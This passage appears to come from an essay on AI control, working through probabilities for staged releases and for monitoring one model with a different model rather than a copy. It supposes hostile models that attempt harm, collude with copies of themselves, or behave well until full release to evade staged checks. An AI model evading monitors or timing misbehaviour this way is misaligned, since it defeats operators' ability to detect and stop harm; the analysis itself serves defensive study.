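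A staged release can reveal a shared fault while few instances are running. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, in which case every instance makes one attempt, with a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught. If 10,000 instances start at once, the total risk is 5%. If the operator first runs ten, waits for the monitors' results and goes no further after a catch, the risk falls to about 0.5%. But the risk stays at 5% if a dangerous model would behave well until the full release. A staged release also takes longer, and the operator may be tempted to cut the early stages short if a competitor is ahead.

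Monitoring a model with a different model, rather than a copy of itself, reduces the chance that both are working against the operator. If each model has an independent 5% chance of being hostile, the chance that both are is 0.25%, compared with 5% when the monitor is a copy. But adding a different model can raise the risk if either one could cause the harm alone, as the earlier example of an operator with ten models showed. A monitor that can only raise alarms avoids most of that problem.

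The second model may be worse at recognising attempts but still catch more of those the first one misses than a copy of the first would, if its mistakes are independent. Suppose an operator already has one monitor that misses 1% of attempts. A second monitor built on the same model also misses 1%, and the first monitor misses half of those too, so about 1 attempt in 200 gets past both. A monitor that misses 5% independently would let only 1 in 2,000 past both, and one that misses half of all attempts independently would do as well as the copy. But the operator has to pay for a second model, share confidential work with another supplier, and keep measuring whether the two models' mistakes are becoming more alike.
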